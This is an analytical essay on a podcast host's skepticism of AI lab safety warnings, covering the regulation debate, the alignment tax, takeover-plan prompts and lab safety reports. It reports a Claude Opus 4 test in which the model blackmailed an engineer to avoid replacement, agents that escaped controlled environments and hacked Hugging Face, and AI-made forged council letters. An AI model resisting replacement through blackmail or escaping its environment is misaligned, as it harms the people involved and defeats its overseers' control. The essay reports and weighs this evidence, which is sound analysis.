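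The most prominent person now making Chris's charge is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. He thinks AI is "too powerful to centralize", and in August 2026 he said a federal regulator would be a "DMV for AI", where models would wait in long queues for approval, as drivers do for licenses at American DMV offices.

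The history of airline regulation gives him some support. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The airline example counts against a licensing agency like the one Altman proposed, because the board decided who could enter the market. It is much weaker evidence against a law that requires large companies to publish documents.

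Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also wanted to leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, defended regulation more generally. He conceded that big restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small ones, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is a little too favorable to regulation, since opening a restaurant costs almost nothing compared with training a leading AI model, and an extra burden matters more in a market with few competitors.

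In September 2026, Sacks said something very close to what Chris had said three years earlier. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his advice to the two companies, which had been asking for ways to slow development at the frontier. Sacks said that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. He said they did not need an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

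A lab can act on its own. Kahn reported that OpenAI had halted parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But a pact between two companies would not bind a third, or any company in China. Sacks had argued in August that regulation would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints. A voluntary slowdown would have the same drawback, so he, like Chris, accepts the race argument for countries but rejects it when a lab makes it.

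His best argument is about the threshold for regulation. In October 2026 he criticized a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The draft treats a model as a frontier system if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Outside estimates put GPT-4 a little above that threshold. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed limit that at first covers only the largest companies will later cover ordinary startups, even if nobody intended it to.

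Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold over time. Altman told the senators in 2023 that any threshold based on computing power would have to change, and that he would prefer one based on what a model can do. Lawmakers could also add a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53, which would exempt small companies however cheap computing became. Anthropic supported that protection in California, and whether it supports the same protection in Washington would be better evidence of its motives than the fact that it still builds AI.

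## Warnings from AI labs about their own models

On 31 March 2023, just over two weeks after GPT-4 came out, Chris mimicked an AI lab on This Day in AI Podcast, saying "we acknowledge the risk, but here's a new announcement". As with the pause letter, he suspected the labs were really worried about rivals. By June he was saying that companies would simply stop if they were frightened.

The complaint that labs recklessly release dangerous models is in tension with the complaint that they dishonestly exaggerate the danger, because a lab can't be reckless about a danger that doesn't exist. Chris could hold both opinions because he had different dangers in mind. He doubted that the labs feared extinction, but he accepted several more immediate dangers that they also wrote about.

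### Dangers he accepted

One was misinformation. Chris had been reading about Microsoft's experiments with GPT-4 and said, "geez, it's good at misinformation". He expected that people would soon not be able to tell whether a person or a machine had made a text, picture or video. In June 2023 he added that anyone could flood academic journals with cheap fake papers, then cite the published ones in more fakes. The subject came up again in September 2024, when the show covered OpenAI's o1 model. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast This Day in AI Podcast* lists a chapter of that episode called "Chris Discusses Malicious Uses".

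In April 2026 he made and posted some misinformation himself. As he recounts in This Day in AI's *We Committed Fraud with OpenAI's New Image Model (and Called Mum)* (2026), he had Kimi K2.6, a cheap Chinese model, write the instructions for OpenAI's new image generator. Neither model objected, and the generator produced a letter announcing fast-track approval for an enormous apartment block, with the local council's logo, the mayor's real name and a fake signature. He posted it to a local Facebook group, where residents responded angrily and one blamed a United Nations agenda. Then somebody tagged the real mayor, and Chris panicked and deleted the post.

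Chris called the work behind the Facebook group prank effortless, which supports his point that almost anyone can now make a convincing fake. A prank on one group doesn't measure how much AI propaganda changes votes, though, and one of the brothers conceded that people could already forge letters with Photoshop. One of the brothers (the transcript does not identify speakers) also said he was glad that the labs had not held the image model back.

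Chris also worried about tools. In March 2023 OpenAI had just announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as grocery delivery. Chris described a Microsoft test in which researchers wrote code to draw a unicorn, left off the horn and asked GPT-4 to add it. The model put the horn in the right place, although it was working only with text. He said its makers had not known when they trained it that it could do this, so they could hardly know what else it might do once it could gather information, take actions and see the results. He thought such tools were a step towards AGI, which he called "more powerful than a weapon".

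The unicorn is a modest example, but the reasoning is sound. Testers can check only for abilities they think of, and every new tool adds combinations nobody has tried. By April 2026 the podcast was treating this as an everyday business risk. One host described AI agents that install code from strangers and so expose a company's data to thieves. He wanted a firewall to inspect whatever an agent sends out.

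### Asking a model how it would take over the world

By June 2023 Chris had asked different models for takeover plans "heaps of times", he said on This Day in AI Podcast. He said the plans always began with hacking politicians' accounts, and joked that such hacks would be the first sign of a real takeover. Michael asked whether the answer just reflected the models' training data. Chris didn't think so, and said it showed "latent knowledge" that the labs would find hard to censor.

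Michael's explanation is better. A language model produces text its training makes likely, and by 2023 journalists had been writing about social media and election interference for years. Different companies train their models on much of the same material, so agreement among the models is not independent confirmation. Chris had also asked for the plans, so they show what a human propagandist could get from a model, not whether a model would seek power or could gain it. He did not quote his prompts or say how many times he tried, so nobody can check the "always".

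### Whether safety training makes a model worse

Chris disliked the labs' attempts to censor their models. In the same episode he explained the "alignment tax", the ability a model is supposed to lose when its makers train it to behave. A lab first trains a raw model to continue text, then turns it into a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people show it good answers and rate its attempts. Chris reasoned that the raw training had already found the best answers, so every correction for safety or politics moved the model away from them, "necessarily making the model worse."

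But the raw model is optimal only for predicting text. Chris himself said that people prefer a chatbot that answers their questions, so moving away from that optimum is part of what makes a chatbot useful. Training a model to refuse some requests may still make it worse at other tasks, but that has to be tested.

On the forum Hacker News, Michael had found some evidence for the tax. Someone who had early access to GPT-4 through Microsoft Research had asked each new version to draw a unicorn in code. The drawings improved until OpenAI started focusing on safety, and then they got worse. Comparing versions on the same task is sensible, but this was only one task, and OpenAI may have changed other things between versions.

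The evidence that the public version of GPT-4 was deteriorating was weaker. An OpenAI employee said the model had not changed. Chris found this believable but suspected the company had altered a filter on top of it. Later in the episode he called it "quite a reasonable argument" that users' expectations had simply risen.

OpenAI had published a more direct comparison in its paper on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model averaged 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after. The training did make the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. So Chris was right that the tax could exist, but the exam scores contradict his claim that the training guaranteed a worse model overall.

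His own experience also contradicts it. He had been switching from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude because Claude gave him better results, even though Anthropic advertised it as the safer model. He noticed this was odd and said that whatever Anthropic's strategy was, it seemed to be working better.

He was less suspicious of OpenAI's motives here than elsewhere. He thought the company was acting out of "self-preservation", to avoid a repeat of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that became racist, rather than trying to control a political narrative. But he also floated a theory he admitted was extremely cynical, that because developers were training rival models on GPT-4's answers, a worse GPT-4 would make those rivals worse too.

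Chris also objected to telling an intelligent system what is right and wrong. He compared safety training to pushing on the rudder of a boat whose sails are set badly, and expected models to resist the training more as they improved. Growing resistance is a reason to worry about advanced AI, but he concluded that the labs should let models form their own opinions. He also expected users to move to open models without these restrictions.

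A lab that believes its own warnings about a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests or withhold it from the public. Chris thought the training spoiled the product, and he had spent weeks in early 2023 predicting that the public would lose access. A lab could therefore do little to satisfy him other than not build the model.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Labs have since published much more alarming results about their own models. Chris's view of the two best-known warnings is unknown, because the page for the May 2025 episode of This Day in AI has no transcript and the April 2026 transcript does not mark which brother is speaking.

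Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page safety report. In one test, its researchers put the model inside a fictional company and let it read internal emails. NextDraft's *Opus Won* says the model learned from them that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs, it threatened to expose the affair.

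This is a better test than Chris's takeover prompts, because the model had to choose an action and nobody had told it to do harm. But the researchers had removed nearly every harmless way to resist, so the result is weak evidence of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. It does show that training had not reliably ruled out blackmail. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) noted that researchers had been warning about such self-preservation for years. The problem was not confined to one model, since NextDraft also cites blackmail rates of up to 96% among leading AI models.

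Blackmail is a strange thing to advertise to companies that are deciding whether to let an AI read their email, although a cynic could say that a story about a scheming machine makes the machine sound clever. Anthropic also reported a test in which the model alerted the authorities to unethical uses, which might worry a business customer even more. The blackmail test got attention, and some headlines were more dramatic than the experiment. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, told readers that the test was fictional, but anyone who saw only the headline could have pictured a real engineer.

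Fortune (2025) defended the publication as transparency and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Treating every warning as a sales pitch carries that risk, because a company that expects ridicule for publishing a bad result has a reason to withhold the next one.

### Claude Mythos and the charge of marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic used the model to look for such flaws so that people could fix them. Chris had mocked labs in 2023 for releasing models despite admitting they posed a risk. One of the podcast's hosts was still unimpressed when Anthropic held this model back.

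On This Day in AI, Sharkey called Anthropic's Mythos model a "media narrative thing" and said, "I'm just not buying in any of that." He also thought it was too expensive for anyone to use. The hosts noticed that Anthropic had listed Mythos's scores beside those of Claude Opus 4.7, the model it was selling, apparently to assure customers that it had a better one in reserve. The security expert Bruce Schneier also argued that Mythos was mostly hype.

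The point about cost has some merit, because a company that can't afford to serve a model to everyone can present the shortage as caution. Anthropic also got a lot of free publicity. The law firm Paul, Weiss discussed Mythos on its podcast twice within weeks, and one of its hosts cited the "immediate hype" as a reason for returning to it. AI Explained pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 82.7% on a test of coding in a computer terminal, against 82.0% for Mythos, but cautioned that the two models were not strictly comparable. A coding score is also at best a rough guide to skill at breaking into software. If GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos, then Mythos was less special than Anthropic implied, but a model with the same dangerous capabilities was already on sale.

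The host's other reason for doubt, that nobody could see the model for themselves, is weak. In the same episode, the brothers dismissed GPT-5.5 as vaporware because developers could not yet use it in their own software. Two weeks later, the notes to This Day in AI Podcast called GPT-5.5 "actually great".

Project Glasswing later found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in important software. That number does not show how many of them a criminal could have exploited, or how many an older tool would have caught. But a program's maintainers can check a reported flaw without trusting Anthropic, which they can't do with a prediction about extinction. Anthropic may have gained from the publicity, but the model had still found flaws that maintainers needed to fix.

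A warning can be true and also help sales. A locksmith who warns a street about burglars will sell more locks, but the burglars may still be real. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is not evidence either way, and people should keep their earlier view and look for other evidence. The company's benefit from the warning is not a reason to think the danger is less likely.

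Warnings can also be bad for business. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. A government's order does not prove that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic may not have foreseen it when it publicized Mythos. But a company that advertises its products as hazardous makes such orders more likely. These orders can also hurt customers. In July Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warned that his country could be denied access to the most capable models, and Australians depend on American companies in much the same way.

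The marketing theory is weakest at explaining incidents that the labs were slow to notice or disclose. The evaluation group METR found in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the break-in at Hugging Face. The Artificial Intelligence Show reported that OpenAI's agent incident had reached further than the company first disclosed. It also reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had left a sealed environment and reached real systems. That is a very low rate, but nobody at Anthropic had noticed any of the three when they happened.
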